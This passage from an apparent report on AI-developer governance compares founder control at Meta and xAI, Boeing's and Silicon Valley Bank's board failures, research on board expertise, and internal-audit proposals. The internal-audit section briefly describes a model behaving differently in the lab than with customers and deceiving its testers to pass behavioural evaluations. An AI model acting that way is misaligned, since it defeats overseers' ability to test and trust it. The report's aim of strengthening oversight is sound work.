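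SpaceX's board consists of five investors, a Google executive, the company's president and Musk. One of the investors, Luke Nosek, sat on the board of the AI laboratory DeepMind before Google bought it. No other director except Musk comes as close to having experience of governing a frontier AI developer. No SpaceX director's biography mentions AI safety either. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO filing shows Elon Musk can retain board control* pointed out that stock exchange rules excuse a company under one person's control from having a mostly independent board. SpaceX nevertheless classifies five of its eight directors as independent. One of the five also sits on the board of Tesla, Musk's car company, and another used to.

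In its June filing, SpaceX planned only two board committees, one for audit and one for pay and nominations, and gave management the main responsibility for assessing risks. Meta's risk and strategy committee at least gives directors somewhere to discuss a dangerous model, although the proxy statement does not say the committee can block one. Neither company has the AI safety committee that Fan and Nguyen want the law to require.

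### Meta's year without a major model

Meta's AI releases were already behind schedule when Zuckerberg reorganised its AI work. MT Newswires' *Meta Platforms Plans to Debut Llama 4 AI Model in April* (2025) relayed a report that the company had repeatedly delayed its Llama 4 models because they did worse than expected on technical tests. Meta released two of them that April and held back the largest, Behemoth.

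Meta had planned to launch Behemoth at a developer conference in April, but moved the launch to June and then to "fall or later", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms*, which also described internal doubts about the model and growing tension within the company. Nusca (2025), in *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, noted that Meta had never publicly committed to a date, so outsiders can measure the delay only against reported plans. Engineers had struggled to improve the model substantially, a problem common in the industry that Zuckerberg's control did not prevent at Meta. OpenAI had the same trouble with Orion, and The Wall Street Journal's *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* compared Behemoth's delay with that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

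Zuckerberg responded on a scale that few chief executives could have managed. In 2025 he created a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and invested about $15 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data. Scale's head, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer, according to Capital Brief's *Meta unveils Muse Spark, first model from Zuckerberg’s superintelligence team*. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, left to start his own company. The small news site AI Productivity reported that Meta also cut 600 jobs in the new unit in October.

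The unit spent nine months on a model code-named Avocado. According to Outlook Business' *Project Avocado & Mango*, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, said of models built in roughly the first six months that there was still "a tremendous amount of work to do post-training". Meta planned to launch Avocado in mid-March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado after internal tests* reported that the model performed worse than the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in reasoning, programming and writing, and that Meta had delayed the launch until at least May. Meta's leaders discussed temporarily licensing Google's Gemini.

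Meta released the model on April 8 under the name Muse Spark (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). That was about 24 days after the original target but more than three weeks before the revised one. Either the team made progress faster than it expected, or managers decided to release a weaker model than they had wanted. The second explanation seems at least partly right, because Meta acknowledged that Muse Spark trailed existing models in coding (Axios, 2026, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). An executive quoted by Quartz (2026) called the model "an early data point on our trajectory".

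Meta released Muse Spark about a year after Llama 4. OpenAI released five main models in that time. Meta then sped up, launching Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9, 92 days after Muse Spark, and another model about five weeks later.

The reorganisation cannot have caused the original delay to Behemoth, which came before it. How much further delay it caused is harder to say, because a team that Zuckerberg had left alone might have repaired Behemoth by the autumn or might have failed to repair it all year. LeCun's departure and the job cuts came during the nine months of work on Avocado and may have slowed it, but the only delay with known dates followed poor test results. The recovery is even harder to explain, because the new managers, the expensive researchers and the additional computing power all arrived at about the same time.

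### The founders who left xAI

xAI had 11 founders besides Musk, and all of them had left by the end of March 2026. Three had gone by the end of 2025, including Igor Babuschkin that August. The other eight left within three months:

| Founder | Left in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Greg Yang | January |
| Tony Wu | February 10 |
| Jimmy Ba | February |
| Toby Pohlen | February 26 |
| Zihang Dai | Mid-March |
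| Guodong Zhang | March 12 |
| Manuel Kroiss | March 25 |
| Ross Nordeen | March 27 |

The total number of departures is more certain than some of the dates. On March 28, The Next Web (2026) counted eleven departures, and Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) confirms Zhang's. Several of the other dates come from AI Directory (2026), which relied on TechCrunch. The dates of the last two departures come from AI Productivity's *All 11 xAI Co-Founders Have Now Left Elon Musk's AI Company*, which wrongly places the other nine in March as well.

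The same week that Wu and Ba left, Musk divided xAI into four groups, for the chatbot, coding, video and a software project called Macrohard. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). A month later he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that the company was starting again from the bottom. Fortune (2026) reported that he compared this to an earlier rebuilding of Tesla.

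Musk also admitted that xAI's coding tools did not work. The Next Web suggested that this gave the researchers who had built them little reason to stay, especially when competitors would pay them extraordinary sums. On that account, the departures resulted from the company's technical problems more than they caused them. But Musk was in charge while the founders built the tools, so his admission also reflects on his management.

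### Promised and actual dates

Musk announces release dates far more freely than most chief executives, so his are easier to check. The table lists them alongside what is known of Meta's internal plans.

| Model | Planned date | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | End of 2024 | Released in February 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| Behemoth | April 2025 | Moved to June, then to "fall or later" | At least 5 months |
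| Grok 5 | End of 2025 | Moved to the end of 2026 | Up to a year |
| Muse Spark | Mid-March 2026 | Released on April 8, 2026 | About 24 days |
| Grok 4.5 | June 8 to 15, 2026 | Released by July 9, 2026 | About 4 weeks |

Grok 3 was late when nearly all the founders were still at xAI. R&D World reported that xAI had planned to launch Grok 5 by the end of 2025, a date it missed before eight of the founders left. Their departures therefore did not cause either model to miss its first date, although they may have delayed Grok 5 further. According to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, Musk said in August 2026 that the model would come out before the end of the year.

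A lack of computing power was probably not the main obstacle. xAI trained Grok 3 on a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips and was training Grok 5 on one with more than 200,000. R&D World suggested that simply making models bigger was bringing smaller gains in reasoning, which would also fit the history of Behemoth and Orion.

Around May 25, Musk announced that Grok 4.5 would be released in two to three weeks, according to BASENOR's *Grok V9-Medium (1.5T) Finishes Training, Release in 2-3 Weeks* (2026), another vendor blog post. By June 28 the model was in private testing at SpaceX and Tesla, and Musk wrote that further training was still improving it (IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026)). The delay looks like the result of ordinary unfinished work and an optimistic forecast. The same launch would have been on time if Musk had promised it in six to seven weeks.

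In the same post, Musk promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026. The company came close at first. Grok 4.5 was out by July 9, Grok 4.6 followed on August 12 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026), and Grok 4.7 came out on September 21. The gaps between these releases were 34 and 40 days, compared with 190 days between Grok 2 and Grok 3 and 140 between Grok 3 and Grok 4.

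The intervals between xAI's main models became several times shorter after it lost its founders, but they aren't directly comparable. The earlier intervals separated generations of models, while the later ones separated versions within a generation. xAI also released smaller updates, such as Grok 4.1, between Grok 4 and Grok 4.5, so counting only main models makes its earlier pace look slower than it was.

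Some of the acceleration was real. The model underlying Grok 4.5 had three times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) as the one Grok was then using on the social network X. Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* that it was also the first model the company had trained with help from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools. Outside data and the much larger model helped, and Musk's new structure may have too, but nobody has published anything that would separate the effects of the three.

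### Fake nude photographs

xAI launched its image and video generator, Grok Imagine, in August 2025. In early 2026 Grok let users create fake nude photographs of real people for weeks, and xAI backed down only under pressure from authorities, The Decoder (2026) reported. Eight of the founders had still been at the company at the end of 2025, so their departures are a poor explanation. The Decoder also thought that Wu's resignation in February probably had nothing to do with the scandal.

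As xAI's chief executive, Musk had the authority to stop it, and senior researchers such as Wu reported directly to him. Zhang oversaw the image product and may have been able to restrict it himself, although the limits of his authority are not public. SpaceX's directors became responsible for xAI only on February 2, when the merger took effect, and they could not have removed Musk if he had refused to act.

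A board with the power to stop a launch would have needed little technical knowledge to use it in this case. Any director could have asked what happened when a user uploaded a photograph of a real person and asked Grok to undress them. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the board could have held the feature back until engineers had blocked such requests. That might have taken days, and it would have spared the people in the photographs. A strong board might still have missed the problem, as OpenAI's directors apparently missed the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. But once the pictures began to circulate, it could have ordered the feature turned off without waiting for the authorities.

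The Decoder's account does not establish whether Musk knew about the risk beforehand, or whether anyone at xAI objected and was overruled. It does show that xAI took weeks over a decision Musk could have made alone and almost immediately, so founder control speeds up decisions only when the founder wants to make them.

Meta, by contrast, deliberately delayed Behemoth and Avocado, though reportedly because the models performed poorly, not because they were dangerous. An outside shareholder might approve of this restraint, but a safety specialist would learn little from it. Meta may now find mistakes easier to correct, because it kept Muse Spark proprietary and could withdraw the model if a serious fault appeared. It cannot recall copies of its earlier Llama models, which it published for anyone to download.

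*SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) suggests that by September SpaceX was promoting safety improvements of its own. The model with these improvements came out 40 days after its predecessor, so more attention to safety did not obviously slow the company down.

### What founder control made possible

The best evidence in favor of founder control is how quickly both companies recovered. *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August 2026 xAI's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on a widely watched index of model ability. Five months earlier, Musk had declared that xAI needed rebuilding, and GPT-5.6 was only 34 days old when Grok matched it. Axios also placed Meta back among the leading developers.

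Recovery was expensive, and the founders' votes probably mattered. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $528 million a year earlier. The loss covers rockets and satellites as well as AI, but shareholders with more votes might well have objected. Zuckerberg could spend billions on a new team soon after the costly failure of Llama 4. A chief executive who answered to an ordinary board would have had a harder time getting approval.

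How much harder the Scale AI investment would have been without founder control is debatable. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $22.9 billion for the first quarter of 2026, so the investment cost about two months' operating income. Many boards would have approved spending that much to rescue a strategic project. OpenAI has also committed a huge sum to a chipmaker, although none of its founders controls the votes. Large investment in AI seems to depend more on having or raising the money than on who holds the shares.

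The recovery also had limits. When Grok 4.5 came out, The Information judged that SpaceX was late to both coding models and voice agents. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.1 still trailed the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on one measure of coding. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, quoted by Platformer, said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models had "opened a large gap with the next-best AIs". Grok 4.6 closed much of that gap on one index a month later, though that index does not measure everything customers want.

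### No consistent effect on pace

OpenAI, Meta and xAI publicly released GPT-5.6, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 within about a day of each other in July 2026. At the time, OpenAI's second most senior executive was resigning, Meta was a year into a reorganisation, and every founder of xAI except Musk had left. Despite these differences in leadership, the companies were responding to the same competitors and had access to much the same technical ideas, which probably affected the timing of their releases more than their boards did.

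Over the longer period, the two founder-controlled companies show no consistent pattern in their pace of release. Both were slower than OpenAI in 2025 and released models at shorter intervals for part of 2026. The same men were in control throughout, so founder control cannot by itself explain the change in pace. All five models in the table missed their first known release date, which counts against the stronger claim that founders keep to their release dates more reliably.

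The evidence that founder control makes releases less careful is somewhat better, but it comes mainly from xAI. One scandal cannot show that founders are generally more careless than boards, especially since OpenAI also rushed its tests of GPT-4o. The scandal does show that few people could have corrected the mistake. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release over the chief executive's objection, while SpaceX's filing describes no committee with that power over Musk.

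Grok 5 will be another useful test because Musk has named a release date and has the money and votes to do as he likes. That date, December 31, 2026, is a year later than xAI first planned, and nobody on SpaceX's board will be able to hold him to account if the company misses it too.

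## Evidence from Boeing, Silicon Valley Bank and studies of other companies

There are only a few frontier AI developers, and most of what their directors do is secret. Boeing and Silicon Valley Bank failed so badly that courts and regulators examined their boards and published much of what they found. Economists have also compared boards and managers across hundreds of companies that did not fail.

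### Boeing's board and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders then sued the directors in Delaware. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the judge's ruling, gives the fullest account of what the board did. The judge was deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so had to treat the shareholders' allegations as true, but many of these rested on Boeing's own minutes and emails.

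From 2011 until August 2019, Boeing's board had five standing committees, and none was responsible for airplane safety. The audit committee handled risk in general but concentrated on finance and production. Engineers could take a safety concern to an internal Safety Review Board, but it handled concerns below the level of the most senior officers and had no way of reporting them to the directors.

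In August 2011 the directors approved the MAX, a redesign of the existing 737 with larger engines. Boeing expected a redesign to take six years, while a new plane could take ten, and Airbus was already selling a more efficient model. Three people at the meeting said that no director asked whether the larger engines affected safety, a question that doesn't require an engineering degree. The engines tended to tip the plane's nose up, so Boeing added software that pushed it down, and the final version relied on a single unreliable sensor. In 2013 managers rejected a feature that would have detected false readings, because of its cost and the extra pilot training. In both crashes the software forced the plane down.

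The directors were slow to react even after the first crash.

| Date | Event | What the directors did |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | First crash, off Indonesia | Heard nothing from the chief executive until November 5 |
| November 23, 2018 | Briefing call with the chief executive | Could choose whether to join; nobody kept minutes |
| December 16–17, 2018 | First formal meeting after the crash | Spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters |
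| February 25, 2019 | Regular meeting | Postponed any internal investigation |
| March 10, 2019 | Second crash, in Ethiopia | |
| March 13, 2019 | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounds the MAX | Discussed grounding it for the first time, after the FAA had acted |
| April 4, 2019 | | Set up a committee on airplane policies and processes |

Many of the directors were political insiders or executives with financial expertise, but at least one already knew how a board can supervise safety. On March 15, 2019, Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He explained that at the medical device company Medtronic, he had begun every board meeting with product safety, before any discussion of money. Collins had been a Boeing director since before the first crash, but the ruling mentions no such proposal from him until after the second. The new committee's chair was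 the only director present at more than half of its 18 fact-finding sessions.

Directors of Delaware companies can be liable if they make no real effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Courts have called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on. The judge in the Boeing case let shareholders pursue both kinds of claim against the directors.

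The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million. According to PropertyCasualty360's *D&O policy responds to Boeing's 737 Max settlement* (2021), Boeing also agreed to add one director with a background in aerospace or safety oversight within a year, and to have at least three such directors in all. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, an account by the shareholders' lawyers, gives a looser definition that also accepts engineering experience for the new director. Under that definition, Boeing could appoint an engineer who has never supervised safety procedures, rather than another director like Collins. The company also agreed to keep the chief executive and chair roles separate, and to appoint an ombudsperson to hear employees' safety concerns.

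Insurers paid Boeing the whole settlement, as ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 MAX Settlement* noted, so the directors paid nothing. Fox Business' *Boeing shareholders reach settlement in 737 MAX board oversight suit* reported beforehand that the directors were not expected to admit wrongdoing. No court decided whether better-qualified directors would have prevented the crashes.

The FAA kept the MAX grounded for 20 months, until November 18, 2020. Boeing estimated its costs at $20 billion, excluding litigation. Airlines had received their first MAX in May 2017, so careless oversight didn't delay the launch and probably sped it up. Boeing saved about four years by not designing a new plane, and the grounding lasted less than half that long. A fairer comparison is with a MAX that had safer software from the start. Adding that software before launch would probably have taken far less than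 20 months, because Boeing would have had no grounded fleet to repair and no distrustful regulators to persuade.

Boeing also made fewer planes. It cut 737 production from 52 a month to 42 in April 2019 and stopped it for several months in 2020. In January 2024, after a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight, the FAA limited production to 38 a month, and it didn't allow 42 until October 2025. The board had had a safety committee for years when the panel blew out. The newer directors had inherited factories with old problems, but the episode suggests that adding experts to a board does not quickly change how people build planes.

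### Silicon Valley Bank's missing risk chief

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies and their investors, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on March 10.

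The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review that spring tying the bank's failure directly to its directors and senior managers. Nine months before the collapse, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2022) had told the directors in a letter that the board could not oversee the bank effectively because it was "lacking members with relevant large financial institution risk management experience".

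ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023) quotes the business professor Noah Barsky, who described the board's risk committee as a vineyard owner, a retired healthcare technology executive, a former Treasury undersecretary, venture capitalists and consultants. This description slightly undersells the committee, since a former Treasury official presumably knows something about interest rates. But the board had a director with much more relevant experience. Barsky pointed out that Thomas King, who had run Barclays' investment bank, was not on the risk committee.

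The supervisors' letter also describes faults that had little to do with expertise. The risk committee had never met the chief risk officer without other managers present, though directors needed no banking experience to arrange such a meeting. The committee also relied heavily on the chief executive to judge the risk officer's performance. Internal audit had left the risk department out of its plans for both 2020 and 2021. The Federal Reserve's 2023 review added that management's reports to the board had not properly highlighted the bank's liquidity problems until November 2022.

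The bank's risk officer then left in April 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the 2023 review, both the supervisors and the bank had concluded that the officer lacked the experience for so large an institution. The search for a successor lasted until December, and a committee of senior risk staff, many of them new, filled in. Replacing an underqualified executive was sensible, but the bank had no successor ready when the officer left, just as interest rates were rising.

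The bank had been breaching its own long-term limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017, so the vacancy did not start the trouble, but it may have made it worse. In April 2022, the month the chief risk officer left, managers responded to a breach by changing their assumptions about how long customers would keep their deposits, which did not reduce the actual risk. A chief risk officer with some authority might have objected, though the previous one had not solved the problem either.

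Supervisors rated Silicon Valley Bank's management satisfactory until 2022, partly because the bank was making strong profits. In *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Fed later described its own 2023 review as internal, with an "expedited timeframe and limited scope". But the Fed's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the bank's leaders in *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

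In September 2026 the Fed announced preliminary findings from an outside review by the consulting firm Starling. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports that Starling concluded supervisors knew or should have known of the bank's weaknesses by March 2022, and that many believed it was personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly. Starling also rejected the 2023 review's claim that looser regulation had contributed to the delays. The Fed has not released the full report, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called it an attempt to rewrite history. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) points out that the preliminary findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews. The findings change little in the evidence about the bank's directors, since the dispute is over why supervisors were slow.

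Regulators and courts examined these two boards because the companies had failed. Other companies with equally inexperienced directors may have done well and so never been investigated. To find out whether inexperience generally leads to failure, researchers need to study those companies too.

### Why expert directors may take more risk

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and did worse during it. This is nearly the opposite of what many observers believed, since they blamed the crisis on directors who did not understand finance.

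Their working paper, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), uses a sample of up to 322 banks, savings institutions and investment banks with more than $1 billion in assets, covering 2003 to 2008. It counts directors as experts if they worked in finance, taught it or a related subject, or invested professionally. Experts made up 22% of independent directors in 2003 and 27% in 2008, and about a quarter of the institutions had none.

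The reason may be that the experts understood who would bear the losses. Suppose a bank with $95 of insured deposits and $5 of its owners' money can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $10 or losing $15. On average the bet loses $2.50. But the owners cannot lose more than their $5, so they either gain $10 or lose $5, an average gain of $2.50. The deposit insurer covers the other $10 of any loss. A director who knows little about finance might reject such a bet because it looks dangerous, while an expert who works for the shareholders has a reason to accept it.

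The timing of the results fits this explanation. In 2006, when markets still rewarded risk, banks with more experts had better stock returns. Among the larger banks, those with more experts also had less capital to absorb losses. In a 2012 version of the paper, Minton and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever the executives wanted.

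Minton and colleagues are careful not to claim that financial experts on boards caused banks to take more risk, since banks that already took more risk may have recruited directors from finance. They had no random or accidental variation in boards to study, and boards changed too little for them to compare each bank with its own past. They also could not rule out that the riskiest banks would have done even worse without their experts. In the whole sample, the link between expertise and stock losses during the crisis disappeared once they accounted for factors such as property lending, but it remained among the larger banks.

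*Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) found a similar pattern among 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Banks whose supervisory boards had more financial expertise took more risk without performing better. These banks belong to their members and have no share price to push up, so the bet described above is a less natural explanation. Froneberg and his colleagues suggest that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

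Other research is more encouraging about what boards can do. *Risk governance*, a study of US bank holding companies, found that banks whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed better and were less exposed to extreme losses. The banks adopted these practices after regulators intervened, so other changes that regulators wanted may partly explain these results. Silicon Valley Bank's board had also set risk limits, but managers got round them by changing a model.

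Outside banking, *Board Expertise* (Dass, Kini and colleagues, 2014) found that companies with directors from their supplier or customer industries tended to have higher value. This may be because companies that expect to do well can attract such directors more easily. OpenAI's two banker directors run companies that are among its customers, so the tie that critics call a conflict of interest could also provide useful knowledge.

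### Whether close monitoring reduces innovation

Directors have limited time, so the more of it they spend monitoring managers, the less they have for advising them. *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2011) compared US listed companies by how much monitoring their independent directors did. It classed a board as an intense monitor if a majority of its independent directors sat on at least two of the three main monitoring committees, which deal with audit, executive pay and the nomination of directors.

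These boards monitored better. They were quicker to replace a chief executive after poor results and overpaid executives less, and their companies manipulated earnings less. But the companies also made worse acquisitions, innovated less, and tended to be worth less when innovation was important to the business. The researchers suggest that managers who feel closely watched avoid projects that take years to pay off.

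A company may also give its directors more monitoring to do because it is already in trouble, and a troubled company may innovate less whoever sits on its committees. *Independent Boards and Innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) deals with this problem better. In the early 2000s, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, US law and stock exchange rules required boards to be more independent. The paper compares how patents changed at companies that had to change their boards and at companies that already complied.

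Companies that switched to independent boards obtained more patents, and other inventors cited their patents more in total. But the additional patents were mostly in familiar, crowded areas of technology, and the numbers of highly cited and uncited patents did not change significantly. The switch seems to have encouraged steady, safe work without producing more breakthroughs.

The comparison is stronger than a simple correlation because the companies did not choose the new rules. It is still reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way, and companies with many insiders on their boards may have differed in other respects. The reforms also concerned independence in general, so a company could have complied by appointing independent directors who did little monitoring.

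This result may not apply to AI developers, because patents differ from product launches and an audit committee does quite different work from a committee that reviews a model's safety tests. If it does, I expect more supervision to produce more versions of existing models and fewer new approaches, with little effect on the time between releases.

### Experiments with management

The evidence on management is better than the evidence on boards, because researchers have been able to run experiments on management. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert, Mahajan and colleagues (2013) offered free consulting to textile companies near Mumbai. Their experiment covered 17 companies with 28 plants. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the experiment. At randomly chosen plants, they stayed four more months to help managers adopt 38 practices, such as recording defects,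 maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock.

In the first year, productivity rose by 17% in the plants that received the full help, compared with the others. Within three years the companies that owned them had opened more plants. Because the full help was assigned at random, better management almost certainly caused the improvement. The main weakness is the small number of companies, which makes the exact figure uncertain. Many of the plants had also started without practices that are standard at most large manufacturers.

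*Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) reports on the same plants about nine years after the experiment. They had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still clearly better managed than the comparison group. Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors lacked the time. So losing managers can do damage slowly, as their successors drop practices whose purpose they never learned.

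Chatterji, Delecourt and colleagues (2019), in *When Does Advice Impact Startup Performance?*, studied companies more like an AI developer. They randomly paired the founders of 100 Indian technology start-ups with other founders for advice. Some advisers managed people formally, with regular meetings, consistent goals and frequent feedback, and others did not. Two years later, start-ups whose founders got advice from a formal manager were 28% larger than the others and 10 percentage points less likely to have failed. The start-ups were small and the researchers did not measure launch dates, but the result is evidence against the idea that routine management only hinders a fast-growing technology company.

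If a team became 17% more productive, it could finish 60 days' work in about 51. An AI developer would save the full nine days only if the launch date depended entirely on people's work. A training run takes as long as the available chips allow, however well the team is managed.

### Losing a chief executive or a close colleague

Companies tend to replace their chief executives when things are going badly, so any study of replaced executives has to separate the effects of the change from those of the trouble that preceded it. Boeing's board dismissed Dennis Muilenburg in December 2019, nine months after the MAX was grounded, and the plane did not fly passengers again for about another year. Someone who knew only when he was dismissed and when flights resumed might mistakenly blame the grounding on the change of leader.

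*Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) compared Danish companies' results when the chief executive was in hospital with their results at other times. Profitability and investment fell during the hospital stays, and the effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people. The absence of other senior executives had no similar effect.

The Danish study is the same kind of test as Fidji Simo's medical leave from OpenAI, and the results agree. OpenAI released two main models while Simo, its second most senior executive, was away. The Danish study suggests that a long illness for Sam Altman would have mattered more. However, the companies in the study were mostly much smaller than OpenAI, and a stay in hospital is temporary. Permanently replacing a chief executive may disrupt work for longer, or improve it if the previous one was bad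 at the job.

Many of the people who left OpenAI and xAI were also leading researchers. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) used US tax and patent records to study inventors who had lost a collaborator to an early death. Eight years after the death, the survivors' citation-weighted patent output was 15% lower than that of comparable inventors, and their earnings were 4% lower. Part of a researcher's productivity seems to depend on particular colleagues, and hiring someone equally clever does not restore it.

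Early deaths are close to random, so the study is good evidence of cause and effect for inventors. Unlike one who dies, a colleague who resigns can hand over work first, but may also go to a competitor or take others along. The loss in the study built up over years, so if Ilya Sutskever's departure from OpenAI had a similar effect on his closest colleagues, it might hardly have shown in the following year's release dates.

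None of these studies measured whether companies launched products on schedule. They are evidence that losing certain people reduces profits or invention, and a delayed release is only one of several possible causes of such a reduction.

### How much of this applies to AI developers

The findings about management probably apply best to AI developers. Recording faults and making sure someone reviews the record matters both in a weaving shed and in a company that tests AI agents. After the Starling review, the Fed began requiring bank examiners to report monthly on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. OpenAI's directors could have asked for similar reports before the attack on Hugging Face.

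The effect of expert directors on risk may also apply to AI developers, depending on what the directors are expert in and whom they serve. An AI developer can lose no more than everything it owns, but a dangerous model could do far greater harm to other people. A director who understands the technology and wants to raise the share price might therefore favour an early release, much as the bank directors favoured risky lending. Paul Christiano is an expert on how models go wrong, and his duty on OpenAI's nonprofit board is to the mission, so the banking studies are poor evidence about him. The studies are more relevant to a venture capitalist on the board of Anthropic or SpaceX.

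Boeing's experience applies only partly to AI developers. Directors at both Boeing and OpenAI lacked a reliable way to learn about safety problems that staff already knew of. But the FAA had to approve the MAX before airlines could fly it and could ground every plane afterwards. AI developers have no regulator with such established powers, although the US government did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Without such a regulator, a rushed release may never lead to a long delay for the company.

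AI developers also release products much faster than Boeing. Boeing's directors had nearly six years between approving the MAX and the first delivery, while OpenAI releases a main model about every 67 days. A board that met once a quarter would not meet at all during some of those release cycles. A review that would barely delay an aircraft could take up a large part of an AI developer's schedule. Most of the statistical studies also use share prices or yearly accounts, but OpenAI is still private and Anthropic has been listed only since November 2026.

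Similar studies of AI developers are nearly impossible because there are so few companies. The last seven intervals between releases of OpenAI's main models, up to GPT-6.2 Astra, have a standard deviation of about 23 days. If a researcher compared them with seven equally irregular intervals from another company, the two averages would have to differ by about 27 days, or 40% of OpenAI's average, before a conventional statistical test could rule out chance. Even then, the companies would differ in money, computing power and much else besides their boards.

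Rapid growth is probably the closest parallel between AI developers and Silicon Valley Bank. In 2022 one of the bank's directors told supervisors that controls always lag growth. The bank had tripled in size in two years, and in August 2022, about two years after it began trying to close the gaps in its risk management, it was still listing them. OpenAI more than doubled its staff in the 11 months to October 2024, and its products changed much faster than the bank's.

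## Governance standards proposed or required for AI developers

Banks usually have to keep an internal audit unit, and European regulators vet the people who run the largest banks. AI developers face much lighter rules. Researchers have proposed standards for their boards and managers, and the European Union, California and New York have each adopted some. Nearly all of these standards concern committees, posts and documents, and very few address whether the people involved know enough to do the job.

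### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a unit that checks whether a company's risk controls work. It is independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argued that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should each have one. None of them seemed to have one at the time.

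Part-time directors learn about risks mainly from executives. A chief risk officer can tell the board how serious the risks are. The head of internal audit advises the board on how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out flaws in the method behind it.

Schuett gives several reasons why a developer's tests might mislead its directors. The developer may not have tested for a particular danger, or the model may behave differently in the laboratory than it does with customers. The people who build a model often help to test it, and they have an incentive to play down worrying results. Most tests also measure only how a model behaves, so a model able to deceive its testers could pass them. Auditors could review the choice of tests, sit in on discussions of the results, and check whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only meet its formal requirements.

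In 2022, by Helen Toner's account, Sam Altman overstated to OpenAI's board how many additions to GPT-4 a safety committee had approved. An internal auditor might have helped by reading the committee's records and telling the directors directly what they showed. Schuett thinks it is hard to tell what an audit unit would have changed in the 2023 crisis.

Schuett's internal audit proposal requires competence of the auditors but not of the directors who read their reports. He thinks the benefits depend mainly on the people involved. Few candidates know both auditing and AI, so he suggests teaching some auditors about AI and some AI governance specialists about auditing. Managers can also gain informal control over an audit unit that is formally independent. And auditors can overlook important areas, as Silicon Valley Bank's did when they left the risk department out of their plans two years in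 a row. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls and less fraud, although companies that are already well run may be more willing to pay for auditors.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, worked out what such a unit would do in practice. They distinguish audits by what the auditors examine:

| Level | What auditors check | How fast the findings go out of date | Friction with releases |
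|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous capabilities, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Fast | High |
| System | Access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Who can approve, stop or escalate a release | Slowly | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. The audits that interfere least with releases are also the easiest to pass with paperwork alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but its staff had not fixed known flaws that attackers later used.

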